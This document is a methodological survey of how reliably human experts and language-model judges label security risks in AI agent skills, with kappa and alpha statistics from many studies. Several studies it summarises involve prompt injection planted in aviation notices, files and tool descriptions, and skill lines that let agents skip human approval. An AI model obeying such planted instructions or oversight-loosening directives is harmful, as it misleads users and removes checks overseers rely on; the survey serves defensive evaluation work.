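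A pilot shows which definitions are too loose. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) wanted to extract explicit, actionable and observable instructions from repository instruction files. An instruction was "observable" if someone could check compliance from the files an agent produced. The team coded 15 files by hand, stopping when new files raised no new kinds of decision, and then wrote a prompt for a language model. With early versions of the prompt, the model accepted too many vague statements as observable, so the team added the requirement that a fairly simple program be able to check compliance by inspecting the files. "Run the linter" fails this test because the files do not show whether the agent ran it.

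Observability remained the hardest criterion to apply, even after it was tightened. On a validation sample, the model's labels were 85.0% accurate for observability, compared with 95.5% for explicitness and 97.3% for actionability. More than 90% of the corrections to the observability labels and the resulting inclusion decisions changed a yes to a no. The first author, who had developed the coding guide, validated the labels alone, so these figures measure how well the model reproduced one person's reading of the guide.

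Human coders also need practice before the main task. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutors, coders reviewed a clearly safe, a clearly unsafe and a borderline example for each risk category. They then labelled a pilot set and discussed their disagreements. Only coders who matched at least 80% of the reference labels went on to the main task.

Coders must work separately during the main task, and agreement should be measured before disputes are settled, because settling them removes the disagreement. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tested agents that operate phones, had two experts label 198 outputs without seeing each other's judgements, the reference labels or the models' names. The study calculated agreement before a third expert settled the disputes, and the 95% interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85.

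### Lines that loosen or tighten human oversight

Sanko and Tian used most of this procedure to study lines in skills that change how much control a human has over an agent. They call a line an oversight directive if it instructs the agent on whether, when or how a human should oversee its actions. A loosening directive lets the agent act with less human involvement, for example by skipping a request for approval, and a tightening directive requires more. Loosening directives are mostly conveniences and show no sign of intent to harm, but they remove a check that could catch an agent's mistake or an attacker's injected instruction.

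The researchers searched 1.53 million English skills with 36 patterns for phrases about oversight. They found 1.37 million candidate units and labelled 2,097 of them by hand or by reviewing a model's suggestions. The codebook went through three versions:

- **First version.** Sanko and Tian based it on known oversight practices. The first author used it to label 100 pilot units while a language model asked about anything ambiguous.
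- **Second version.** The pilot led to clearer definitions, tie-breakers for overlapping categories and a rule about who acts. A tool that acts on its own does not count as a directive, but telling the agent to act does. The first author and a language model then independently labelled 400 new units.
- **Third version.** Most disagreements in that round came from ordinary engineering instructions, or documentation of command options, that a coder had mistaken for directives. Sanko and Tian therefore added three questions for coders to answer before they apply the detailed rules.

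The coder first decides whether the unit concerns human control over the agent. If it does, the coder decides whether it tells the agent to act or only describes something. If it tells the agent to act, the coder then decides whether it leaves the human with more control or less. For example, a table cell explaining that the option `--yes` skips all prompts concerns human control but only documents an option, so the coder labels it a "mention" and never has to decide whether it loosens oversight. If a step tells the agent to run a command with that option, the coder labels the step as loosening. It also helps to ask whether deleting the unit would change how much control a human has.

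The codebook also has twelve decision rules for recurring cases where coders applied the same definitions but chose different labels. Sanko and Tian derived the rules from disagreements in the pilot and the 400-unit round. The paper does not list all twelve, so another team would need the full codebook to repeat the labelling.

The paper states that it counts an instruction not to stop as loosening oversight even if it only tells the agent to continue after a failed step, not to skip a human check. Nine of the 30 units about not stopping were like this. Excluding them lowers the estimated share of candidate units that loosen oversight from 13.3% to 12.7%, so the total depends little on this choice. A registry that wanted to block lines that loosen oversight would still have to decide whether to block "don't stop at the first failure".

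### What the rise in kappa shows

Cohen's kappa rose on every measure after the second revision:

| Round | Units | Main label | Loosening or tightening | Mechanism | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second version | 400 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Third version, first test | 200 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Third version, second test | 400 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The main label is loosening, tightening or neither. The mechanism is the kind of oversight a directive affects, such as confirmation or reporting. The scope is the condition under which a loosening directive applies, for example only during automated tests.

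Both tests of the third version used units that had not been used to write it, so they are much better evidence than a second pass over the 400 units that had prompted the changes. The rise in agreement from 0.80 to 0.82 is too small to count as an improvement with samples of this size, but it shows that agreement held up. The earlier rise from 0.67 is probably too large to be chance, but the rounds used different units, so they do not isolate the effect of the new wording.

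Agreement on scope improved most, from little better than chance to a kappa of 0.85. However, kappa for scope covers only units that both coders labelled as loosening, which means at most 61 units in the final test. Similarly, the column for loosening or tightening covers only units that both coders considered directives. Its high values suggest that coders rarely confuse loosening with tightening, and that recognising a directive is harder than judging its direction.

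The samples also limit what the kappa values mean. Kappa depends on how common each label is, and Sanko and Tian deliberately included many units from rare categories. They also estimate that their search patterns found only 32% of loosening directives (interval 14% to 75%). The kappas therefore do not cover the many directives worded in ways the patterns missed, which may be harder to recognise.

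The main weakness is that the second coder was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the first author settled every disagreement. As precautions, Sanko and Tian gave the model only the codebook and each unit with its context, and sealed its labels with a timestamp before comparing them with the first author's. They acknowledge that no second human coder was available. A kappa of 0.82 shows that this model can apply the written rules much as the first author does. Two security reviewers might agree less, since experts can disagree about risk even when they share a codebook.

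The larger problem is that the author who settled disputes had also helped develop the codebook and was the first coder. If this author had an unusual view of what counts as oversight, nobody else could have corrected it, and it would have entered the reference standard. For about half of the 2,097 units, the author reviewed labels suggested by the model, changing 8.4% in one set and 4.0% in another. Sanko and Tian rightly exclude these sets from their reliability figures, because seeing a suggestion can influence the reviewer. The most useful next step would be for a second person to label the final 400 units using only the codebook.

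### Testing the question instead of the model

Sanko and Tian also tested whether existing scanners find loosening directives. They used the final 400 units, of which 61 were loosening, and measured performance with F1. This score combines precision and sensitivity, which many papers call recall:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)
```

F1 is 1 if a scanner flags every loosening unit and nothing else. It is low if either precision or sensitivity is low, so a scanner can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 doesn't depend on how many harmless units the scanner correctly leaves alone.

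The scanners were NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a skill scanner from Cisco. Both can combine fixed rules with a language model, in this case GPT-5.4. Sanko and Tian counted a unit as flagged if a scanner reported a problem of at least medium severity on its line or quoted the unit. They also had GPT-5.4 label the units directly using their own codebook.

| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Flags on tightening directives |
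|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 24% |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 13% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 23% |
| Either scanner with GPT-5.4 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with the codebook | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 4% |

The best scanner configuration flagged a unit if either scanner did. Its rates imply that it raised about 110 flags and found 31 of the 61 loosening units. With the codebook, GPT-5.4 raised about 52 flags and found 37. Most of the improvement in F1 therefore came from fewer false alarms.

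Many of the scanners' false alarms came from guardrails, which are lines that protect the user. SkillSpector's rule for excessive agency flags "do not auto-approve" and "never overwrite silently" as well as instructions that do the opposite, because it detects the dangerous phrase but ignores the negation. A skill that forbids risky actions can therefore get more warnings than one that never mentions them. The codebook avoids most of these errors because the coder has to decide whether a line gives the human more control or less.

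Flags on whole skills were even less informative. With GPT-5.4, SkillSpector flagged 90% of the skills whose sampled unit was loosening, 79% of those whose unit was tightening, and 85% of those whose unit was neither.

Sanko and Tian conclude that the question, not the model, limits the scanners. The result supports this, but the comparison favours the codebook in two ways. The researchers created the reference labels with the same codebook they gave GPT-5.4, whereas the scanners look mainly for malicious or vulnerable skills. A low F1 here therefore does not show that the scanners are bad at finding malware. With the codebook, GPT-5.4 also received one preselected unit at a time, while the scanners had to find the relevant lines in whole files. A fairer test would keep the input the same and change only the question.

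The codebook did not make GPT-5.4 a reliable judge either. It missed 24 of the 61 loosening directives, and its kappa with the final labels was 0.62 on the main label. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.82 with the author on the same units. The two values are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5.4 was compared with the labels after the author had settled the disputes, but the difference is a reason to test every model that will use a codebook.

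### Why agreement after discussion is not reliability

Coders who discuss their disagreements and then label the same items again usually agree more. They may have clarified the rules, but they may also have remembered their decisions about each item or deferred to a persuasive or senior colleague. Agreement reached this way does not meet Krippendorff's requirement that coders work independently.

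A study of attacks on websites shows how large the effect can be. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, built a test set of 240 web requests. Most contained a payload, the part of a request that carries out an attack, such as a database command typed into a search box. Three security specialists assigned scores for how well an explanation captures a payload's intent. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two scores are close:

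| Stage | Weighted kappa between pairs of coders |
|---|---|
| First round, working separately | 0.22–0.41 |
| After detailed scoring anchors | 0.53–0.65 |
| After feedback and discussion | 0.93–0.97 |

The anchors describe what earns each score. For example, an explanation scores 3 if it identifies the right type of attack but describes the mechanism incompletely. The rise to 0.53–0.65 probably reflects clearer instructions, though the coders had seen the payloads before. The last row comes from a round in which the coders discussed their scores and settled on final ones. Sun and colleagues say it describes only convergence and do not offer it as evidence of reliability. In a second dataset, kappa for whether a payload was disguised rose from 0.61 to 1.00 after disputes were settled, as one would expect whatever the quality of the codebook.

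Sun and colleagues also asked a fourth expert to check 200 entries. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical scores on which 1 is perfect, was 0.854 for the intent scores. It was 0.865 for plain payloads and 0.726 for disguised ones, which are harder to judge. This check is much more informative than the 0.93–0.97 figures because the fourth expert had not taken part in the discussions. But Sun and colleagues call it a "re-verification", which may mean the expert could see the existing scores. Those scores could then have influenced the expert, just as a model's suggestions can influence a reviewer, and blind scoring would rule this out.

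Severity needs its own definitions and test, because a model can recognise an attack and still rate its severity too high, which a single accuracy figure would hide. The three specialists agreed fairly well on a five-level severity scale from the start, with kappas of 0.71–0.80, and the fourth expert's ratings gave a kappa of 0.82. Four language models identified the type of attack correctly in 93–95% of cases but matched the experts' severity level in only 35–55%. They rated 41–60% of the items too high and 3–18% too low.

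### Using reasons to improve a codebook

A label records a coder's decision but not the reasons for it, which a codebook's author needs. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct missing reasons with a language model. For each text that people had already rated, the model produced 16 chains of reasoning, each ending in a rating. The researchers kept the first chain whose rating matched the human one and called it an inferred thinking trace.

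A language model then used these traces to rewrite the codebook. It turned sample traces into step-by-step instructions and used typical criticisms from the traces to describe each rating level in more detail. Zhang and colleagues gave the original and revised codebooks to four models from different companies. The eight tasks included rating stories, essays, translations and chatbot answers, but none concerned security.

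With traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, agreement improved modestly. The average intraclass correlation between the four models rose from 0.580 to 0.621, and their average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361. In one example, the original codebook described levels of story complexity in vague terms such as "somewhat simple". The revised codebook told the models to identify elements such as characters and plot, and then to consider how well the story developed them. Two models that had rated a story's complexity 1 and 3 both gave it the human rating of 2 under the revised codebook.

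On one task, rating how engaging a story was, the models agreed less with each other after the codebook was revised, but their ratings moved closer to those of humans. The intraclass correlation between models fell from 0.883 to 0.810, while their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.303 to 0.380. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old codebook may have encouraged a shared bias. If so, a team that chose the codebook with the highest agreement between models would have chosen the worse one.

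An inferred trace may also give the wrong reason for the right rating, because the filter checks only the rating. A security reviewer might rate a skill as risky because it reads a session token, while the model gives the same rating because a software dependency has no fixed version. A codebook built from that trace would lead future judges to treat the dependency as the risk.

He and colleagues avoid this problem by asking experts for their reasons. Six models applied an early codebook to 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, and the researchers looked for those on which the models disagreed strongly. Experts labelled some of these and explained their decisions, and a language model used the explanations to revise the codebook. Models using the revised codebook matched the experts' reference labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that two experts had revised over six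 months. When experts instead answered general questions about the difficult cases without seeing the transcripts, the best version reached 60.5%.

Written reasons about real disputed cases therefore seem a good use of limited expert time, although 64.9% still leaves many errors. The method misses mistakes that all the models share, because only disputed cases reach the experts. If every judge overlooks a certain kind of theft, the experts will see no examples of it. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a small random sample that people code by hand, which gives such cases some chance of appearing. A revised codebook also needs a new test, since even small wording changes can alter a judge's labels.

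### A specimen codebook entry

The following entry, made up for illustration, covers only the risk of sending data somewhere the user would not expect. The author's intent and the severity of the harm belong in separate entries.

```
LABEL
  Undisclosed transfer

A unit is one sentence, bullet point, table cell or line of code, read with its heading, the units before and after it, and the skill's description.

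Each unit is labeled YES or NO by applying three tests in order. The first is whether the unit tells the agent to do something. If it only describes or forbids an action, it is labeled NO. The second is whether the action would send the user's data to another person, service or computer. If not, the unit is labeled NO. The third is whether the description tells the user both what data will be sent and who will receive it. If it does, the unit is labeled NO; otherwise it is labeled YES.

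BORDERLINE YES
  "Send the error log to our support server", in a skill
  whose description mentions only formatting logs.

BORDERLINE NO
  "Post the summary to the user's chosen channel", in a
  skill that says it posts email summaries there.

GUARDRAIL: ANSWER NO
  "Never upload the user's files."

MISSING EVIDENCE
  If the destination is in a file you cannot see, answer
  CANNOT TELL. Do not guess.

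RECORD
  Copy the words that support your answer.
```

A pilot would soon expose gaps in this entry. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a skill that tells the agent to include the user's SSH keys in its response. One coder might answer no to the second question because the response goes back to the user. Another might answer yes because the keys also pass to the company that runs the model and may remain in its logs. The wording allows both readings, so the team would have to choose one, perhaps by adding a rule that putting a password or key into a response counts as a transfer. The team would then need to test the revised entry on skills that neither coder has seen.

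## How judges compare with human experts

Researchers can compare a judge with a human reviewer by having both answer the same question from a codebook. The simplest measure is how often the judge agrees with one person. That rate is hard to interpret alone, because a judge that matches an expert on 80% of skills may be doing badly or may be doing as well as a second expert would.

Researchers therefore ask at least two people to label the items separately. They then compare judge-human agreement with human-human agreement on the same items, as Nakamura and colleagues did for political texts. The human figure is a benchmark for agreement under that codebook. It doesn't prove that anyone is right, and it may be so low that almost any judge could match it. The two figures can also be equal when the errors differ. For example, people might disagree about borderline skills while the judge misses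 obvious theft. Formal tests for replacing a human annotator refine the comparison but still use the people's labels as the standard.

Judges and human experts should also be compared against the same kind of label, whether one person's or a consensus. An average or a majority vote cancels out some of the mistakes in individual labels. A judge can therefore agree better with a consensus than two people agree with each other, even if it is no more reliable than either person.

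### Whether a skill uses data appropriately

In *SkillPrivus*, Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026) compared a judge with individual people on a privacy question. They looked for skills that do their advertised job but use personal data in ways the user would not expect. One skill is advertised as a way to "talk to your Apple Health data", but it also sends users' health questions, along with a secret access key, to an outside vendor not named in its description.

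The system divides each skill into "data moves", single operations such as reading, saving or sending a piece of information. The judge, an open-weight model named gpt-oss-120b, then decides whether each move is a violation. It applies contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. No written list of norms exists, so the judge infers what the skill's description and the type of data would justify, and checks whether the move goes beyond that.

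Three doctoral students in science and engineering separately labelled 311 moves from 21 skills. They saw the skill's description, the relevant source lines and the system's account of where the data went, but not the judge's norm or verdict. For each pair, Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues left out moves that either member called unresolvable, then averaged the results over three pairs. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

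| | Two annotators | An annotator and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.478 | 0.346 |
| Implied chance agreement | about 68% | about 74% |

Krippendorff's alpha across the three annotators was 0.380. One of the paper's two explanations for the low coefficients is prevalence, since nearly all moves are appropriate. The annotators' averages are consistent with two people who each flag about a fifth of the moves. If the labels had split evenly, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.67. Prevalence therefore lowers the coefficient a good deal, but even 0.67 would only just reach Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

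Prevalence less easily explains why the judge's kappa was lower than the annotators', since they all labelled the same moves. When raw agreement is equal, a lower kappa means that more of the agreement would be expected by chance. The averages fit a judge that flags about 10% of moves where a person flags 20%. In that case, when one annotator flags a move, another also flags it nearly 60% of the time, but the judge does so only about a third of the time. These estimates are rough because they rely on averages and the annotators may have flagged moves at different rates. Still, the judge's 83.2% raw agreement is weak evidence, because a judge that called every move appropriate would agree with a person who flags 20% of moves about 80% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

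The gap in kappa could also be due to chance. With 311 moves, the margin of error on a single kappa of this size is roughly ±0.15, and probably more because the moves come from only 21 skills. The sample is too small to show whether the judge is as good as another annotator.

The paper's other explanation is that annotators disagree on borderline cases because the task is subjective, not because of labelling errors. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The annotators spent about two hours on the task, or about 23 seconds per move, so some of the disagreements were probably slips. They were not privacy specialists either, although the paper describes the judgement as one that "human experts themselves contest". The researchers also chose skills that were clear and easy to read, and people would probably disagree more about other skills.

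The main finding of *SkillPrivus* is that 307 of 563 skills that handle personal data, or 54.5%, contain at least one potential violation. The comparison with people does not validate that figure, because it covers only single moves, and the skills contain 39 moves on average. If a judge wrongly flagged just 2% of harmless moves, independently of one another, it would flag more than half of all harmless skills of that length. The results also depend on the model. On 37 skills from NVIDIA's catalogue, gpt-oss-120b flagged 7.3% of moves, while GPT-5 flagged 2.7% when it ran the whole analysis instead. The students' labels test only gpt-oss-120b.

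### Two pilots with different standards

Experts can disagree often even when they are not confused. In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, Brooker (2026) studied language models that read NOTAMs, the official notices that warn pilots about closed runways and other hazards. Brooker planted false text in some notices and asked models to assess the safety of an airport. Two professional pilots then used a written rubric to label 142 of the models' outputs as compromised, defended or inconclusive, without knowing which outputs came from an attack. Brooker later excluded five outputs because they contained an implausible notice.

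The pilots gave the same label to 47% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.21. Reviewer A called 80% of the attacked outputs compromised, and Reviewer B called 25% compromised. On outputs with no attack, the rates were 35% for Reviewer A and zero for Reviewer B.

A had a much lower threshold than B for calling an output compromised. In 67 of the pilots' 72 disagreements, A called the output compromised and B did not, while the reverse happened twice. If the rubric had merely confused them, they should have disagreed in both directions. Nearly everything that B considered a failure was also a failure to A. Different flag rates also limit how often two people can agree. If one flags 80% of the outputs and the other flags 25%, they must disagree on at least 55%, however carefully they read. Given their flag rates across the whole sample, the pilots could agree on at most roughly half the outputs,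 so their 47% agreement was close to the maximum.

The outputs that fell between the two thresholds passed on a made-up authority to the crew. In one example, a notice about a broken tower frequency also contained an invented "exemption code ALPHA-ZERO". The model correctly rated the frequency problem as high risk, but it also told the crew that the code applied. The sample contained 48 such outputs. A called 98% of them compromised, and B called 14% compromised. B considered an output sound if the risk level and the real restrictions were right, while A counted any false authority given to the crew as a failure.

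To check whether B had overlooked the planted text, Brooker showed both pilots eight of these outputs again with the text marked. A still called all eight compromised, while B changed two and kept six as defended. Missed text therefore explains some of the gap, but different standards seem to explain more, although eight hand-picked cases are a small sample. The pilots also disagreed about what the rubric covered. A flagged outputs that contained no attack because A counted ordinary errors as compromised, such as declaring an airport safe without any notices about it.

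These pilots also show how misleading the human benchmark can be. Brooker's main judge, which took the majority verdict of three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a kappa of 0.35 with one pilot and 0.23 with the other, compared with 0.21 between the pilots. The usual comparison would rate the judge above a second expert, even though its verdicts fell between the pilots' two standards. It judged 71% of the outputs with a relayed authority to be compromised. On the 65 outputs where the pilots agreed, its kappa was 0.57. That is a fairer test of whether the judge recognises a failure, but it leaves out every output that the pilots disputed.

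Some of Brooker's conclusions hold under either standard. Planted text raised the share of compromised outputs by 45 percentage points according to A and by 25 according to B, so both pilots found that the attacks worked. Their estimates of how often a model fails would differ widely, however. A registry that blocks individual skills has the same difficulty, because it has to decide whether each one is risky enough to block.

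### Numerical scores and very small samples

Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *MedSkillAudit*, had experts score 75 medical research skills from 0 to 100. The experts also assigned each skill one of four release levels, from "Reject" to "Production Ready". The study measures agreement on the scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the skills:

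```
ICC = V_skills / (V_skills + V_raters + V_error)
```

V_skills is the variance between skills, V_raters is the variance that arises because some raters score higher than others, and V_error is everything else.

The experts' ICC was 0.300, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.49. By this estimate, about 70% of the variation came from the raters or noise. The two scores for a skill differed by 13.8 points on average, enough to move many skills from one release level to another. The experts chose the same level for only 28 of the 75 skills.

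The experts had no calibration session beforehand, and two people shared the role of the first expert, so better preparation might have improved agreement. Agreement also depended on the type of skill. The experts disagreed about the release level of all 15 academic writing skills but only one of the 15 protocol design skills.

The automated system, which combines fixed checks with an agent run by Claude, reached an ICC of 0.449 with the average of the experts' scores. Hou and colleagues stress that this exceeds the 0.300 between individual experts, but being compared with an average gives the system an advantage. If two experts have an ICC of 0.30 with each other, a third of the same quality should reach about 0.37 with their average, which is well within the system's interval of 0.25 to 0.61.

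The order reverses on release levels, where the experts agreed with each other more (weighted kappa 0.270) than the system agreed with their consensus (0.215). The release level determines what happens to a skill, so these results don't show that the system could replace an expert.

For academic writing, the system's ICC with the experts was −0.567, so it tended to give lower scores to the skills the experts preferred. Its rubric treats cautious wording and regular paragraph structure as signs of machine-written text, but the experts saw them as good scientific style. Adding raters would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the rubric measures something the experts don't care about.

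In the smallest comparison, which is closer to a registry's work, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Luna review 25 tool descriptions for signs of malicious instructions. The review was part of *Is it my preference?*, a study of attacks on agents' memory. Two annotators agreed with each other on 92% of the descriptions (kappa 0.78), and the model matched the final human labels on 88% (kappa 0.69).

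Those figures correspond to 23 and 22 of the 25 descriptions, so the judge and the humans differ by only one description. A rough 95% interval for the judge's kappa runs from about 0.35 to 1. The descriptions also came from five attack methods, each applied to the same five topics, so they vary much less than descriptions of 25 unrelated tools would. Bu and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as reliable as an individual annotator. They may be right, but a much less reliable judge could easily have produced the same result.

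### Is behaviour easier to judge than intent?

People tend to agree more when they label what an agent did. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in files and other material that agents encountered while doing software tasks. Three annotators read 219 run records and labelled whether the agent had complied with the planted instruction, recognised and refused it, or carried on unaffected. Their kappa on compliance was 0.851, with an interval from 0.801 to 0.896.

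Although people agreed closely with each other, GPT-4o-mini, which scored the full benchmark, had a kappa of only 0.527 with the human consensus and missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people saw compliance. A majority vote of three models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.918. However, the researchers deliberately drew 100 of the 219 runs from those on which the three models disagreed, so a single model probably looks worse on this sample than it would on ordinary runs.

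Some agent behaviour can be measured without anyone interpreting a transcript. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid code that steals a secret in software repositories, then gave coding agents ordinary tasks there. An attack counted as successful if a test server received the secret. Deciding whether the agent had warned the user required interpretation, so the researchers had GPT-4o label the transcripts and checked its labels against human ones. One measure cannot replace the other. Adding security rules made warnings more common but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came too late.

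*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied the comments that reviewers leave on changes to agent instruction files. Its coders reached a kappa of 0.918 on whether a comment raised any concern about the change. Kappa averaged 0.72 on which of 16 kinds of concern the comment raised, and was lower for a few kinds that required more judgement. Kappa was 0.630 on whether a comment was about the instruction file at all, but this figure is hard to compare with the others because simple rules had already settled 92% of the comments, leaving only the difficult ones.

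The next table sets the human comparisons side by side. All values are kappas, weighted in the case of the release levels.

| Study | Question | Items | Between people | Judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooker | Is the output compromised? | 137 | 0.21 | 0.35 and 0.23 |
| Hou and colleagues | Which release level fits? | 75 | 0.27 | 0.22 (consensus) |
| Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues | Is this use of data appropriate? | 311 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
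| Bu and colleagues | Is the tool description malicious? | 25 | 0.78 | 0.69 (final labels) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Did the agent comply? | 219 | 0.85 | 0.53 for one model, 0.92 for three (consensus) |

The pattern has clear exceptions. The pilots had the lowest agreement of all, even though they could see everything the models had written. Conversely, Liu and colleagues' researchers reached an agreement of 0.83 on whether a skill was vulnerable, and Bu and colleagues' annotators reached 0.78 on malicious instructions, both from text alone.

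A better explanation may be that people agree when the written rules specify the fact that decides a case. Liu and colleagues gave their researchers 14 patterns to look for. Under the *INFUSE* codebook, an agent has not complied if it merely notices, quotes or reasons about the planted text. The pilots' rubric evidently did not settle a similar point, since the pilots disagreed about outputs that repeated planted text beside a sound verdict. When Brooker later asked two models the narrower question of whether an output relayed planted content, they agreed with a kappa of 0.80 across 3,778 outputs.

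Such rules are easier to write for behaviour, because an upload either happened or it didn't. But these studies also differ in their coders, items and label frequencies, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would have the same people read the same skills and judge both where the data goes and whether the author meant harm.

Even if the first question is easier, it might not be the one a registry needs answered. Competent readers would all agree that the note-syncing skill described earlier reads a session token, but they could still disagree about whether a registry should publish it.

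### Disagreement as error or as information

On one view, each item has a correct label, and a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake and the researchers must settle it. Bu and colleagues asked a third annotator to decide, and Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge with the human consensus. When the experts were one release level apart, Hou and colleagues chose the level closer to their combined score, and when they were further apart, the stricter level. The resulting reference standard has one label per item, and any departure from it counts against the judge.

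This works well for oversights and questions of fact. If one annotator misses an upload in a long transcript, the others should correct the label. But the method of settling disputes becomes part of the standard. Under Hou and colleagues' rule, a judge that sides with the more lenient expert in a serious dispute is always counted as wrong, whatever that expert's reasons.

On the other view, disagreement is information about the item. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues treat no single label as the truth, and Brooker reports both pilots' standards without averaging them. The reference standard then keeps every person's label, which preserves differences that a majority vote removes. Suppose two of three reviewers call one skill risky and all three call another risky. A majority vote labels both skills risky, so a judge that passes either one is marked as making the same error, even though one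 reviewer agreed with it on the first skill and none did on the second.

But calling a task subjective can also excuse hurried work or a vague codebook. Much of the disagreement on one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks disappeared when the codebook was made clearer. Before researchers decide to keep disagreement, they can check whether it was avoidable. They can have the coders label some items again after a few weeks, or point out the relevant evidence and see who changes their mind, as Brooker did. A coder who changes the label had probably missed something, while one who keeps it and can explain why is probably applying a different standard.

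A registry cannot both publish and block a skill, so it eventually has to choose one standard. That choice is a matter of policy, because experts may agree on every fact and still differ about how much risk users should accept. The safest reference standard records each expert's original label and reasons next to the settled label. If the registry later adopts a stricter policy, it can score the judge again without paying experts to reread every skill. A standard that stored only averages would not allow this. For example, the midpoint of the two pilots' rates is about 53%, which matches the models' failure rate in neither pilot.

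## When automated judges are compared with one another

Expert labels are expensive, so many studies compare automated judges with each other instead of with people. These comparisons can cover a whole registry and show how much a verdict depends on which judge produced it, but not which judge is right. They measure reproducibility only if the judges apply the same definitions independently, and the scanners on a live registry usually don't.

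### Three scanners on one registry

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 public ClawHub skills, collected on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines on a skill's files and checks web addresses against reputation services. It detects known malware but not instructions that give an agent too much power. Static analysis searches text and code for fixed patterns, such as dangerous commands, exposed passwords and untrusted download sources, but doesn't assess whether the skill's purpose justifies them. SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to assess what the instructions and declared capabilities would let an agent do, but it may miss harmful code in the bundled files.

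| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged by this scanner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.75% | 1,821 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.57% | 805 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.71% | 26,527 |

Here, a skill counts as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the total. Cohen's kappa was 0.045 for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, 0.054 for VirusTotal and static analysis, and 0.082 for static analysis and SkillSpector.

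Koc and colleagues stress that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. SkillSpector, which flagged 49% of all skills in the registry, accounts for 91% of these single flags. The scanners' results are still weakly related. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged, both higher than its overall rate.

The scanners look for different things, so low agreement doesn't mean that any of them performs poorly. *Skill or Threat?* (2026), a study of skill scanners, notes that they also use different risk categories, and that researchers have to work out how the categories relate before they can compare reports. Counting shared flags skips this step, so two scanners that flag the same skill for unrelated reasons count as agreeing, although neither finding supports the other.

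### Why alpha is negative

The published counts are enough to calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the three scanners together, although Koc and colleagues do not report it. On 35,132 skills, at least one scanner raised a flag and at least one did not, so two of the three pairs of scanners disagree on each of those skills.

```
labels = 3 × 67,453 = 202,359
flags  = 5,225 + 4,434 + 32,856 = 42,515

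Do = (35,132 × 2/3) / 67,453 = 0.347
De = 2 × 42,515 × 159,844 / (202,359 × 202,358) = 0.332

alpha = 1 − Do/De = −0.05
```

This calculation treats a failed, outdated or missing scan as "not flagged", as Koc and colleagues do in their kappas. Alpha can be calculated without such scans, but the published combinations do not separate them from other unflagged results. They make up less than 3% of each scanner's results, so they probably have little effect on alpha.

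Alpha is negative even though all three kappas are slightly positive, because alpha pools the scanners' very different flag rates when estimating chance agreement. VirusTotal and SkillSpector agree on 53.3% of skills. Chance agreement for the pair is 51.1% under kappa but 59.5% under alpha, so their kappa is slightly positive and their alpha is −0.15. Static analysis and SkillSpector have an alpha of −0.12 for the same reason. VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills, so their alpha and kappa are both about 0.05.

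The flag rates also limit how high alpha could go. Even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal flagged, and VirusTotal had flagged everything static analysis flagged, alpha would be only 0.15. If each scanner had placed the same number of flags at random, alpha would be about −0.12. The actual value is roughly a quarter of the way up this range. It mostly reflects how much more often SkillSpector raises a flag, so it doesn't mean that the scanners systematically contradict each other. But a registry still can't replace one scanner with another and expect similar results.

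### Why SkillSpector rarely flags malicious skills

ClawScan, the registry's final judge, labelled 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The scanners' flag rates differ sharply between these groups:

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
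| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

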